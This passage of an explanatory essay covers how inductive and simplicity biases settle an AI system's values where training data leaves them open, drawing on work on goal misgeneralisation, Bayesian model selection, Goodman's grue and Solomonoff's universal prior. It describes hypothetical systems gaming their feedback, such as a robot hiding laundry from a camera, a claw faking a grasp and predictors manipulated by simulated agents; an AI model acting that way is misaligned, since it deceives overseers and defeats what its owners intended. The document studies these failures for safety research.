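# Simplicity bias and inductive bias as sources of values beyond the training data

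## What training data leaves open

Inductive bias is whatever in a learning procedure, other than the data, leads it to generalise one way rather than another. Simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards models that are simple by some stated measure, such as the number of bits needed to write them down. These biases matter in machine learning, where programs get their behaviour from examples, because the examples can fit several incompatible hypotheses equally well. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. It also matters for AI safety, because examples can leave open what a system will pursue as well as what it will predict. The bias of the learning procedure then settles part of the system's values, whether or not anyone chose the bias for that purpose.

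In machine learning, a model is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into the word "cow" or a camera image into a movement of a robot's arm. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers using examples, called the training data, and the training score measures how well the model does on those examples. Developers may write the score as an error to lower or a reward to raise. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, lowers the training error through repeated small changes to the parameters. Generalisation is how the trained model behaves on inputs that were not in the training data.

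Developers normally check generalisation by testing the model on a random part of the data held back from training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe a good result on such a test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. The guarantee does not cover off-distribution situations, meaning kinds of situation that were rare or absent in training. Soares retells an old parable about this in *The Value Learning Problem* (2015). A classifier was trained to pick out photographs of woods with a tank hidden among the trees. It did very well on the photographs held back from training but poorly on new ones. The photographer had taken the pictures without tanks on a sunny day and the pictures with tanks on a cloudy one, and the classifier had learned to tell bright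 images from dark.

### Counting the rules that fit

Suppose a model has to answer yes or no in 20 possible situations. A rule is a complete list of 20 answers, so there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible rules. A teacher labels 12 of the situations with the right answer, and every rule that disagrees with a label is eliminated. The answers in the other 8 situations can still be yes or no, so 2^8 = 256 rules have a perfect training score.

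For any one of the 8 unlabelled situations, 128 of the 256 rules answer yes and 128 answer no. The labels give no reason to expect one answer over the other unless something besides the labels counts against some of the rules. The no-free-lunch theorems extend this point to learning methods in general. One more label would halve the number of rules to 128, and a single rule remains only once all 20 situations are labelled. A held-out test does not rule out any more rules, because the same 256 remain whether the teacher trains on all 12 labels or trains on 8 and tests on the other 4.

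Training data leaves much more open in real tasks. Thirty yes-or-no features give about a billion possible situations, and a million labels would leave more than 99.9 per cent of them unlabelled.

This matters because training does not always return the same rule, and the rule it returns may not be a good one. D'Amour and colleagues took working systems from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and trained each several times on the same data with the same model specification. They varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that determines a network's starting parameters, among other things. The resulting models had equivalent held-out scores. But in every application, they performed differently on at least some stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover, such as accuracy within a subgroup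 or on images with added noise. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) bases a measure of it on the number of ways to fit the data that yield different off-distribution predictions. In the example above, that number would be 256 if the procedure could return any of the rules.

According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), two settings of a model's parameters can both score well on the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Which setting training produces depends on the model's inductive biases and on random effects.

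### A tie between two goals

Training data can also fail to distinguish between two goals worth having, or between a goal worth having and one that only resembles it. A household robot might learn to tidy a living room by having its owner review several hundred examples of finished rooms and approve the good ones. In every approved example, the toys are in their box, the books are on the shelf and the floor is clear. Both "put things where the owner wants them" and "make the room look tidy to the camera" fit these examples. The two rules lead to different actions when the owner leaves a half-finished jigsaw on the table, or when the robot finds that the camera can't see behind the sofa. Under the second rule, the robot breaks up the jigsaw and pushes the laundry behind the sofa.

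A system's values, in this sense, are what it pursues or ranks as better. The word implies no feelings, and Shah and colleagues do not even require that a system hold an explicit representation of its goal, as long as its behaviour amounts to competent pursuit of it. (Philosophers of science also speak of values when they mean standards for choosing among theories, such as accuracy, scope and simplicity. Those are epistemic values, and a learning procedure can embody them without giving the finished system any particular goal.)

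*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes similar robots. One tries to maximize the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but later, given the chance, it scatters the dust again so it can keep sweeping. Another tries to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner and ends up vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant. Both would have scored well in a home where the only dust within easy reach was on the floor.

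More data of the same kind would not separate these goals, and even data that could separate them may not. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent whose reward depends on whether a lamp is on. Pressing a button always turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent that values button presses and one that values lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp and not the button press, but training can't use this to favor one agent over the other because it selects on outputs, which are the same for both.

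### Where a bias sits

AISafety.info, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, illustrates inductive bias with a person who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the last line to predict later levels. The straight lines come from the person's method, not from the data. The predictions are passable close to the data, but further out they fall without limit, while real energy levels go up and down. Adding more points would not fix this, because the method can never match a repeating pattern far outside the range of the data.

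Such a preference can enter a learning procedure at several points. The model class determines which rules the procedure can express. If the class in the 20-situation example held only rules that look at a single feature, most of the 256 would never be candidates. A prior, the weight given to each hypothesis before the data are seen, keeps every rule available but favors some from the start. In a neural network, much of the bias comes from the architecture, the layout of its parts. The training method also matters, because gradient descent moves in small steps from a starting point and may be unable to reach a model that scores well if all the models around it score badly. Earlier training can add bias too. A language model learns first from a huge body of text and then from a much smaller set of examples of good conduct, and what it learned from the text affects how it generalizes from the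 examples.

Small architectural changes can shift a model's inductive bias enough to affect its performance. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the activation function, a simple curve through which a network passes its intermediate results. They tuned the curves on one dataset, froze them, and trained new models from scratch with them, so only 128 numbers carried over. Across more than 6,000 small language models, curves tuned for a given dataset improved training efficiency or final performance on that dataset in all seven cases, while curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on ordinary language and code. The team measured how well the models predicted text and answered mathematics questions, but did not test whether the curves affected a model's goals.

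Simplicity bias can come in by the same routes. Hubinger and colleagues list an explicit penalty on large or numerous parameters, the implicit tendency of network architectures to fit simple functions, and limited capacity, which forces a network to compress. If all 12 labels in the counting example are "yes", the rule "always yes" is far shorter than a rule with a list of exceptions, so a bias towards short descriptions would select it from the 256. Claims about simplicity need to state the measure used, because different measures can favour different systems. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for short descriptions to favour systems that search for good actions as they run, and a preference for fast computation to favour stored rules of thumb.

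### Imprecise and misspecified criteria

How much a bias can influence the result depends on what is wrong with the score. A criterion, such as a score, reward or fitness measure, is imprecise if several different models satisfy it equally well, and misspecified if it ranks a wrong behaviour above the intended one. The robot's approvals are imprecise as long as both rules earn the same marks. They become misspecified if the owner judges rooms from the camera image alone and gives extra marks for speed, because hiding the laundry is quicker than sorting it.

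The difference shows up in the arithmetic of training. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, write the general learning problem as the search for a model f that minimises E(f) + λΩ(f). E is the error on the training data, Ω is a penalty (on complexity, say) and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Let R be the intended model and W an unwanted one. If E(R) = E(W), any positive λ, however small, hands the choice to Ω. If W has the lower error, the procedure prefers R only when

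λ(Ω(W) − Ω(R)) > E(R) − E(W).

The bias now has to outweigh the score, and a λ large enough for that will also make it outweigh the score in places where the score was right. Biases in the architecture or the training method have no separate term in the formula, but they are limited in much the same way. The better training lowers the error, the less these biases can do to keep W out.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give an example from self-driving cars, in which a model learns to imitate human drivers and is scored on the accuracy of its predictions. Model A predicts slightly better than model B on wide, empty roads, where data is plentiful, but much worse around rare hazards. A gets the better average score even though it is more dangerous. Because the scores differ, the choice between the two models does not depend on inductive bias. Shalev-Shwartz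 and Shashua propose replacing the single score with many separate requirements, each with its own threshold, so that skill on empty roads cannot make up for a failure to avoid a collision. They would then test the model on requirements it has not encountered before. This may fix a misspecified score, but success on the new requirements still depends on how the model generalises, and they describe the question of when it will succeed as an open problem.

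D'Amour and colleagues draw a similar distinction between underspecification and what they call structural failure. They illustrate structural failure with a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious spots. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so the best-scoring model had to use it, but it would be missing in a clinic where no doctor had yet marked the skin. To tell the two problems apart, they suggest comparing models from identical training runs. The models should share the defect if the score is at fault, but may differ if several models tie for the best score. Variation between runs is therefore good evidence of a tie. Uniformity is weaker evidence of a bad score, because a strong bias could break a tie the same way every time.

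Some failures are hard to classify as faults of reward or of generalisation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which people rewarded a simulated claw for grasping a ball. The system learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp. Ngo and colleagues class this as misspecified reward, since the rewards did not match what the designers preferred. Yet if a real grasp would have earned the same approval, the system probably learned the fake one because it was easier to learn. In other cases, the fault lies entirely in generalisation. Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for systems that received correct feedback throughout training and still competently pursue an unintended goal afterwards.

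### Natural selection as an imprecise criterion

Natural selection is the most familiar example of a criterion that many different sets of drives could satisfy. It favored organisms roughly according to how many copies of their genes they and their relatives passed on, and it produced creatures that pursue food, comfort, company and sex. Soares points out that people who learn that sex evolved because it led to reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent.

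In the ancestral environment, an animal that liked sweet food would have eaten fruit, and so would an animal that wanted descendants and had worked out that sugar would help. Hubinger and colleagues suggest why evolution produced the simpler drive. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to infer that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas pain takes little computation. Nothing that early humans could see or touch revealed that DNA exists, so the wish to spread one's genes would also have required an inborn model of what genes are, which would have added a lot to the description length. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, in a passage reproduced in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, call organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than maximisers of fitness. For example, people whose diet has too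 many calories and too few vitamins do not start to find lettuce delicious.

If drives that took little computation to follow led to better decisions, they also led to more offspring, so selection favoured them directly and the alternatives were never exactly equal in reproductive success. Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues more directly against it, on the grounds that evolution shaped genomes that set up a learning process, and each person then learns afresh from birth. On this view, modern humans are a new training run in a new environment, so the contrast between them and their ancestors is not an example of one trained system meeting unfamiliar inputs. This is a serious objection to forecasts about AI that rely on human evolution, but it does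 not affect the narrower point that selection for reproduction does not fully determine a creature's drives.

### Four questions to put to a bias

Anyone who studies a case of this kind can ask which options the data leaves tied, what breaks the tie, which outcome results, and who or what set the tie-breaker. In natural selection, the tie was between drives that led to the same behaviour among our ancestors. A preference for drives that needed less computation and a shorter description in DNA helped break the tie, and the result was a taste for things like sugar. No one set that tie-breaker. In the robot's case, an engineer who chose a camera and a network architecture based on price may have set it without considering jigsaws.

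The claim that a bias selects some values is weak. Training ends with one set of parameters, so if the data leave two goals tied and the finished system pursues one of them, something besides the data must have determined which, even if chance played a part. Saying that a bias selects the intended values is a much stronger claim, and it requires a reason to expect the intended goal to rate well on whatever the bias favors, such as simplicity.

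Hubinger and colleagues argue that several unintended goals will usually be simpler than any intended one, because many goals fit the training data and only a few of them agree with the intended goal everywhere. Soares gives the example of a system trained on real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated low. The person who assembled the data never thought to include a puppet with a low rating, so the simplest generalisation that fits may be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable. A system that learned this could fill the world with smiling puppets.

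The argument from numbers is inconclusive because it assumes a measure of complexity that makes the intended goal complicated. Maier and colleagues trace both good and bad generalisation to the same simplicity bias in deep learning. This bias favours shortcuts, such as recognising an insect by the leaves behind it, but also general mechanisms that carry over to new cases when they match the structure of the world. "What the owner wants" is very long when spelled out in pixels, but it may be quite short for a network that has already learned a concept of other people's wishes from earlier training.

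## Bayesian model selection and the choice of a curve

Bayesian statistics contains a preference for simple models that nobody has to add by hand. A statistician starts with a prior for each hypothesis, then uses Bayes's theorem to turn it into a posterior, the weight the hypothesis deserves once the data are in. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D, the theorem gives

P(H₁|D) / P(H₂|D) = [P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

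The Bayes factor, P(D|H₁) / P(D|H₂), measures how strongly the data favour H₁ over H₂. Multiplying it by the ratio of priors gives the posterior odds. In *Values in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2025) describes Bayes's rule as a general rule that needs both a prior and data to yield any conclusion, and he reports wide agreement that no prior is neutral. Simplicity can affect the posterior odds through the Bayes factor or the priors, but only the Bayes factor depends on the data.

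### How averaging penalises flexible models

A hypothesis is often a whole family of models with some parameters left open. "This coin has an unknown bias" covers every chance of heads from 0 to 1, and each of those chances gives the data a different probability. To compare the family with a rival, a statistician averages these probabilities, weighting each parameter value θ by its own prior π(θ). The average is the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence:

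Z = ∫ P(D|θ) π(θ) dθ.

Take a given sequence of 10 flips with 5 heads. A fair coin gives it a probability of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or 0.00098. For a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the average is

∫ θ⁵(1 − θ)⁵ dθ = 5! × 5! / 11! = 1/2,772,

or 0.00036. The fair coin wins by a factor of 2.7, even though the rival family has a fair coin among its members. If 9 of the 10 flips are heads, the fair coin still gives 0.00098, but the average for the unknown bias rises to 9! × 1! / 11! = 1/110, or 0.0091. The family with the unknown bias now wins by a factor of 9.3.

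Each hypothesis divides a total probability of 1 among the possible results. The unknown-bias hypothesis gives every number of heads from 0 to 10 the same probability, 9.1 per cent. The fair-coin hypothesis gives 24.6 per cent to 5 heads and only 1 per cent to 9. A flexible family covers more possibilities, so it gives less probability to each, and model selection favours a rigid family whenever the result falls where that family concentrated its probability. *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection* (Rougier and Priebe, 2019) reproduces a well-known drawing of this by the physicist David MacKay, which compares a low, wide curve with a tall, narrow one at the same observation.

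*Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) writes the marginal likelihood as a product, Z = ℓ_max × W. Here ℓ_max is the probability that the best-fitting parameter value gives the data, and W, the Occam factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the penalty for flexibility. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) credits the name to a 1988 paper by Gull, which inspired MacKay's work. For the coin, the numbers are:

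| Heads in 10 flips | Fair coin | Unknown bias, best value (ℓ_max) | Occam factor (W) | Unknown bias, average (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00098 | 0.00098 | 0.37 | 0.00036 |
| 9 | 0.00098 | 0.039 | 0.23 | 0.0091 |

MacKay derived his version of the penalty from an approximation that can perform poorly. Rougier and Priebe found an exact version, in which the logarithm of the evidence equals the logarithm of the fit minus a term they call flexibility. Flexibility is the logarithm of the ratio of the posterior density to the prior density at the fitted value. After 5 heads in 10 flips, the posterior density at a bias of one half is 2.7 times the prior density, so the flexibility is about 1. A model is flexible in this sense if the data can narrow its parameters to a small part of the range that the prior allowed.

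The penalty therefore depends on the prior for the parameters as well as on how many there are. If the bias had to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the model would still have one open parameter, but after 5 heads the Occam factor would be 0.94, which is almost no penalty. Widening the prior increases the penalty. Suppose the data place a parameter well inside a range 10 units wide. Spreading the prior evenly over 1,000 units instead of those 10 would make the evidence 100 times smaller, although the fitted curve would be the same. This penalty is separate from the prior for the family as a whole, which a statistician can lower if the family looks implausible.

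### Two curves through three points

Averaging can only penalise a hypothesis that has something left open. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example using the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19 like the hours on a clock. A learner has seen an unknown function take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The rule f₁(x) = x fits. So does

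f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

because the product is zero at each of the three points. At x = 0, however, f₁ gives 0 and f₂ gives 9.

Both rules are fully specified, and both give the observations a probability of 1. The Bayes factor is therefore 1, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If a learner ends up more confident in f₁, all of that extra confidence came from its prior. The same is true of the household robot's two rules, which both predict all of the owner's approvals. A goal with many details left open, such as a separate unknown place for every toy, would have a lower marginal likelihood than either rule.

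A statistician might try to break the tie by comparing families of curves. There are 361 straight lines in this arithmetic, and one of them fits the three points. There are 130,321 rules of the form a₃x³ + a₂x² + a₁x + a₀, and 19 of them fit. If every member of a family starts with equal weight, the marginal likelihood is 1/361 for the straight lines and 1/6,859 for the larger family, which favors the lines by a factor of 19. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family, x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members. Only f₂ fits, so this family ties with the straight lines.

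The second family looks rigged because its first two terms come from f₂. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what, other than an existing preference for f₁, makes it look more rigged than the straight lines. Without that preference, the two families are in the same position, since each does well if it contains the true function and badly if the other family's function is the true one. The marginal likelihood can compare families that someone has already defined, but it can't determine which curves to group together.

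Knowledge of the subject can sometimes justify breaking such a tie. Sterkenburg adapts an example in which a chemist finds that a sample of a salt has a particular crystal form. If the chemist already accepts that each crystalline substance has a single characteristic form, one sample is enough to conclude that all samples of the salt have it. The prior then expresses a belief about crystals that the chemist can defend. An engineer who prefers the robot's intended goal because it is "simpler" would need a similar belief about how goals arise in training.

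### Two criteria that disagree

Marginal likelihoods are often hard to calculate, so statisticians frequently use a shortcut. They fit each model, take the logarithm of the probability it gives the data (the log-likelihood), and subtract a penalty for each adjustable parameter. Hirotugu Akaike proposed the first criterion of this kind in 1973, with a penalty of 1 per parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), introduced in 1978, uses a penalty per parameter of half the natural logarithm of the number of data points.

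With 100 data points, the BIC penalty per parameter is ½ log 100 = 2.3. Suppose an extra bend in a curve takes one more parameter and raises the log-likelihood by 2. The bend passes Akaike's criterion with a net gain of 1 but fails the BIC with a net loss of 0.3. With 50 data points, the BIC penalty would be 1.96, and the bend would pass both. Both criteria are ways of choosing the simplest curve that fits well, but with 100 points they lead to different curves.

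The BIC approximates the penalty that the marginal likelihood applies. Rougier and Priebe show that, in a standard linear model with normally distributed errors, the gap between the BIC penalty and their flexibility term settles down to a constant as the data grow. That constant depends on the prior and on the amount of noise, and it could easily exceed the 0.3 that decided the example. They advise against using the BIC as a substitute for the real calculation. *On the safe use of prior densities for Bayesian model selection* (2022) points out another difference. These criteria charge the same for every parameter, whereas a Bayesian can set a different prior, and so a different penalty, for each one. (Neural networks need another correction, based on a quantity called the free energy, because many of their parameter settings produce the same function.)

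Akaike's penalty has a different justification. When a statistician fits a curve to noisy data, each adjustable parameter lets the curve fit some of the noise. Compared with the best curve in the family, the fitted curve therefore scores about half a unit higher per parameter on the data used to fit it, and about half a unit lower per parameter on new data with different noise. Subtracting 1 from the fitted curve's score for each parameter corrects for both differences and gives an estimate of how well the curve will predict new data.

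Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, use this result against a traditional view that data give no indication of a curve's form and that something else, such as a prior or a taste for simplicity, has to settle it. They argue that data can support one form over another through an estimate of predictive accuracy. On their account, simplicity needs no separate defence, because a simpler family is preferable when its fitted curve will probably predict better. Akaike's formula gives the rate at which to trade simplicity against fit.

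This is a good way to decide how many bends to allow. It also makes the disagreement between the criteria look less arbitrary, because they serve different aims. In large samples, a useless parameter passes Akaike's test about 16 per cent of the time, and more data does not lower that rate. With 100 data points, it passes the BIC about 3 per cent of the time, and the rate falls as the data grow. Someone who wants good predictions may accept a few useless parameters to avoid missing weak effects, which someone who wants to identify the true model may be unwilling to do, so choosing a criterion means choosing between epistemic values. Rougier and Priebe show that anyone who replaces flexibility with another penalty is in effect adding a correction to the evidence, and they suggest that a client could fairly ask what is wrong with the evidence that needs correcting.

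But Akaike's argument is about noise and assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, so it offers the same kind of assurance as a held-out test. The rules f₁ and f₂ have no noise to fit and no parameters to adjust, so both criteria score them equally. Forster and Sober also hope to explain why unified theories are better than ad hoc ones. Their argument is weaker there, because many famous choices between theories, such as that between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy, did not depend mainly on measurement error.

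### Grue and the choice of language

The most direct way to break the tie between f₁ and f₂ is to give f₁ a higher prior because it is shorter to write down. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why length is an unreliable basis for this. He defined an object as "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald examined after the date.

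"Grue" is more complicated than "green", because its definition mentions a date, only in a language that has "green" and "blue" as basic words. Suppose another language instead has "grue" and "bleen" as basic words, where "bleen" means blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. A speaker of that language has to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Counting words therefore favours whichever hypothesis is easier to express in the chosen language.

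Programming languages have the same problem. In most of them, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones. But one could easily design a language in which the second program is a single instruction and the first takes several. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data equally well, so users of the two languages who trust the shorter program will disagree about the next digit.

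Ebtekar and colleagues make the general point that any prior can be presented as a preference for simplicity, because one can always construct a code in which a hypothesis with prior probability ν has a length of about log₂(1/ν) bits. The most probable hypotheses then have the shortest descriptions. Saying that simplicity favours a certain goal therefore means very little until one names the description language and defends that choice.

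Goodman's own solution was to trust words like "green" that have a record of use in past predictions. That fits how people reason, but inferring from past success which words to trust in future is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a version of the no-free-lunch result for this case. They show that however many problems a learner has solved, those problems rule out no answer to the next one unless the learner already assumes that new problems resemble old ones.

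### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer can generate. Its hypotheses are programs for a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program written for any other computer. The prior probability of a string of bits x is the sum

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p),

taken over the programs p whose output starts with x (leaving out any program that merely adds bits to another one on the list). This is the chance that a computer fed with random coin flips would print x. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so 10 extra bits cost a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that this method, known as Solomonoff induction, has excellent theoretical results and solid philosophical foundations, and that it resolves several old puzzles about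 confirmation.

Its main attraction is a guarantee that needs no assumption about where the data come from. If a predictor gave probability p to what then happened, its loss is log₂(1/p) bits, so a fifty-fifty guess costs 1 bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. M is a weighted sum over all programs, and a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. If a 100-bit program generates the data, M therefore gives the data a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and its total loss can never exceed 100 bits, however long the sequence runs. (Learning theory has related guarantees for methods that computers can actually run.)

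No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains why with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can compute the predictor's output at each step and choose a next bit to which it gives a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never does better than chance on it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

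Solomonoff's prior also depends on the choice of universal computer. Defenders point to the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x on computer U. For any other universal computer V,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of a program that lets U run V's programs. The constant c is the same for every x, so its importance fades as the data grow. But Sterkenburg stresses that the theorem sets no limit on c when the computers themselves are open to choice. For any particular sequence, the difference between the complexities on two computers can be as large as one likes. Since 10 bits are enough to turn even odds into odds of 1,024 to 1, a suitable choice of computer can make "grue" beat "green" on any finite collection of emeralds.

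Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the theory's predictors are reliable. The same predictors can be written without mentioning program length, as mixtures of all the hypotheses with other weights or as the output of a computer fed with something other than fair coin flips. They are reliable because they give some positive weight to every hypothesis in the class. A prior that favoured long programs over short ones for the first million bits would have the same long-run guarantee if it left no program out, so the guarantee lends little support to Occam's razor.

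### Replies, and a dilemma

Defenders reply to both main objections. They say the choice of computer matters less as evidence accumulates, because any two versions of the prior give positive weight to the same hypotheses and so their predictions converge with probability 1. They also say that the prior, though uncomputable, is an ideal that real systems can approximate, for instance by searching for short programs within a time limit.

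Sven Neth argued in 2023 that these replies conflict. Putnam's argument applies to any approximation that a computer can run, so each one must give zero probability to some computable sequence. If two approximations rule out different sequences, the proof that they converge no longer applies, and they may even move further apart as they learn from the same evidence. A system that has to make actual predictions needs a computable approximation, so the choice of language may permanently affect its conclusions.

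A physical system can act only on probabilities it can compute, and nothing in a machine's construction would make an uncomputable prior the one it really holds. It therefore seems hard to avoid the problem by treating the approximation as only a tool for estimating the machine's true, uncomputable prior.

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity has no absolute meaning and try to define it relative to what a learner can already access. They call this store of information the learner's information vantage point, and they let the prior's programs read from it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a command that downloads it is short, so the play is simple for a learner with an internet connection. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than this prior only if its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. The store also makes the choice of programming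 language matter less, because a learner with every known language in its store needs only a few bits to switch between them.

This is the best answer so far to the objection that the language is arbitrary, but it makes the prior depend on the learner's position rather than on reason alone. Ebtekar and colleagues say that the engineer who builds an AI system sets its vantage point. For a system connected to a library of human science, "green" would be much easier to find than "grue". Reading about people might similarly shorten the description of "what the owner wants", but it might also shorten the description of "what the owner can be persuaded to approve". Ebtekar and colleagues claim that no realistic alternative will predict much better than their prior, but not that their prior will predict accurately. Their theorem also assumes unlimited computing time.

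### Agents inside the hypotheses

These guarantees all limit the total size of a predictor's errors, but not when the errors occur. In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that this leaves room for manipulation, because some of the programs in Solomonoff's prior might contain intelligent agents who influence its predictions for their own purposes. This became known as the argument that the universal prior is "malign", and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) develops it at length.

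Solomonoff's prior gives shorter programs more weight, regardless of how long they take to run. A short program can encode simple laws of physics, simulate billions of years and produce a civilisation. Its members might work out that people in other worlds base important decisions on the universal prior. They could then make an easily located part of their world display the data those people would be observing. A program that simulates their world and reads off the display is now a hypothesis about the data. It predicts correctly until an important decision comes up, then predicts whatever would lead to the decision the civilisation's members want.

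*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of use that would attract such agents. People ask the predictor in advance what a person would conclude after thinking for a year in a sealed room, then act on the answer. An agent who could change that prediction could change what those people do.

The manipulation works only if the manipulated hypothesis has a prior at least comparable to the honest one's. This could happen because the honest hypothesis is also long. It has to specify the laws of our world and then pick out one sensor at one place and time. The agents can concentrate on the sensors whose readings matter most, so the manipulated hypothesis may need fewer bits to pick one out. Suppose the honest program takes 500 bits and the manipulated one 490. If both fit all the data so far, the manipulated program is 1,024 times as probable when the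 decision is made.

The guarantee on total loss offers little protection against individual confident errors. If the honest program is 500 bits long, the predictor's lifetime loss can't exceed 500 bits. A confident error that gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1,024 adds 10 bits of loss, so the guarantee allows up to 50 such errors. The manipulated program loses posterior weight as soon as its prediction fails, but by then people may have acted on that prediction.

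The honest and manipulated hypotheses are tied in their predictions, but the way the tie is broken would introduce a goal that appears nowhere in the data. The prior's designer would have set the tie-breaker by choosing to penalize only length, and agents the designer never considered would have exploited it.

*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether the agents could do what the argument requires. They live inside a program with finite resources, while the predictor they hope to manipulate weighs every program, including theirs. They would have to understand the predictor well enough to control its output, using far less computing power than it takes to run it. A reply in the comments argues that such gaps are common because algorithms that solve the same problem differ greatly in efficiency, so a manipulated hypothesis needs only a more efficient method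 than the predictor that contains it. That is plausible for a wasteful predictor, but harder to assess for the ideal one, whose predictions no agent in a computable world could calculate exactly.

Another objection is that agents in different simulated worlds would want different things, so their efforts to push a prediction one way or the other might cancel out. This may reduce the expected harm, but if competing manipulators hold most of the weight, the prediction still reflects the balance among them rather than the honest hypothesis, and nobody knows what that balance would be.

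Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, describes a more basic doubt that he used to hold. If reasoning with the universal prior is correct, and it leads to the conclusion that the reasoner's observations probably come from a simulation whose owners may interfere, then people should take that possibility seriously too. The prediction would be a sound conclusion from the evidence, not an attack. Wyeth has since partly changed his mind. The doubt is most persuasive to someone who already accepts the universal prior as the standard of good reasoning. Anyone who considers its choice of language and its disregard for running time arbitrary has less reason to defer to it, and could change the prior to give less weight to programs that need more computation, such as those that simulate a civilisation.

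No existing system runs Solomonoff's prior, so the argument is a warning about an idealized predictor rather than a finding about trained models. Ebtekar and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that modern AI systems roughly approximate universal induction, including work in which Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network on the output of randomly generated programs. Those programs ran under a time limit, so this training gives little support to a hypothesis that must simulate billions of years before making its first prediction.

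## A digit recogniser and the case for simple models

No computer can run Solomonoff's prior, so engineers need another way to narrow down the rules a system can learn. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues did this for a neural network that reads handwritten digits. In his paper on values in machine learning, Sterkenburg uses their network to ask what reasons engineers have for such limits. The network received 16-by-16-pixel greyscale images and classified each as a digit from 0 to 9. The training images came from zip codes on letters that passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York.

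LeCun's team knew that a small feature of a shape, such as the end of a stroke, can appear anywhere in an image, so a detector that is useful in one place is probably useful in others. They therefore gave the network detectors that each look at a small patch, and made it reuse each detector at every position. Networks of this design are called convolutional. If a patch is 5 pixels square, it has 12 × 12 = 144 possible positions in the image. Separate detectors for all of them would need 25 × 144 = 3,600 adjustable numbers, while one shared detector needs 25.

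The team also wanted as few free parameters as possible without losing too much computing power, because they expected a narrower range of possible rules to make correct generalisation more likely. The belief about strokes might be wrong for other kinds of data, but this reason seems to hold for any subject, so it would justify simplicity itself.

### The Occam bound

A short calculation shows how strong the general reason is. Assume that the training examples and the future cases are independent random draws from the same source. Before anyone looks at the examples, fix a code that gives every rule its own string of bits, with no string forming the start of another. Let L be the length of a rule's string, m the number of examples, and d a small probability of being misled by an unlucky draw. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every rule that gets all m examples right has an error rate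 on future cases of at most

(L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

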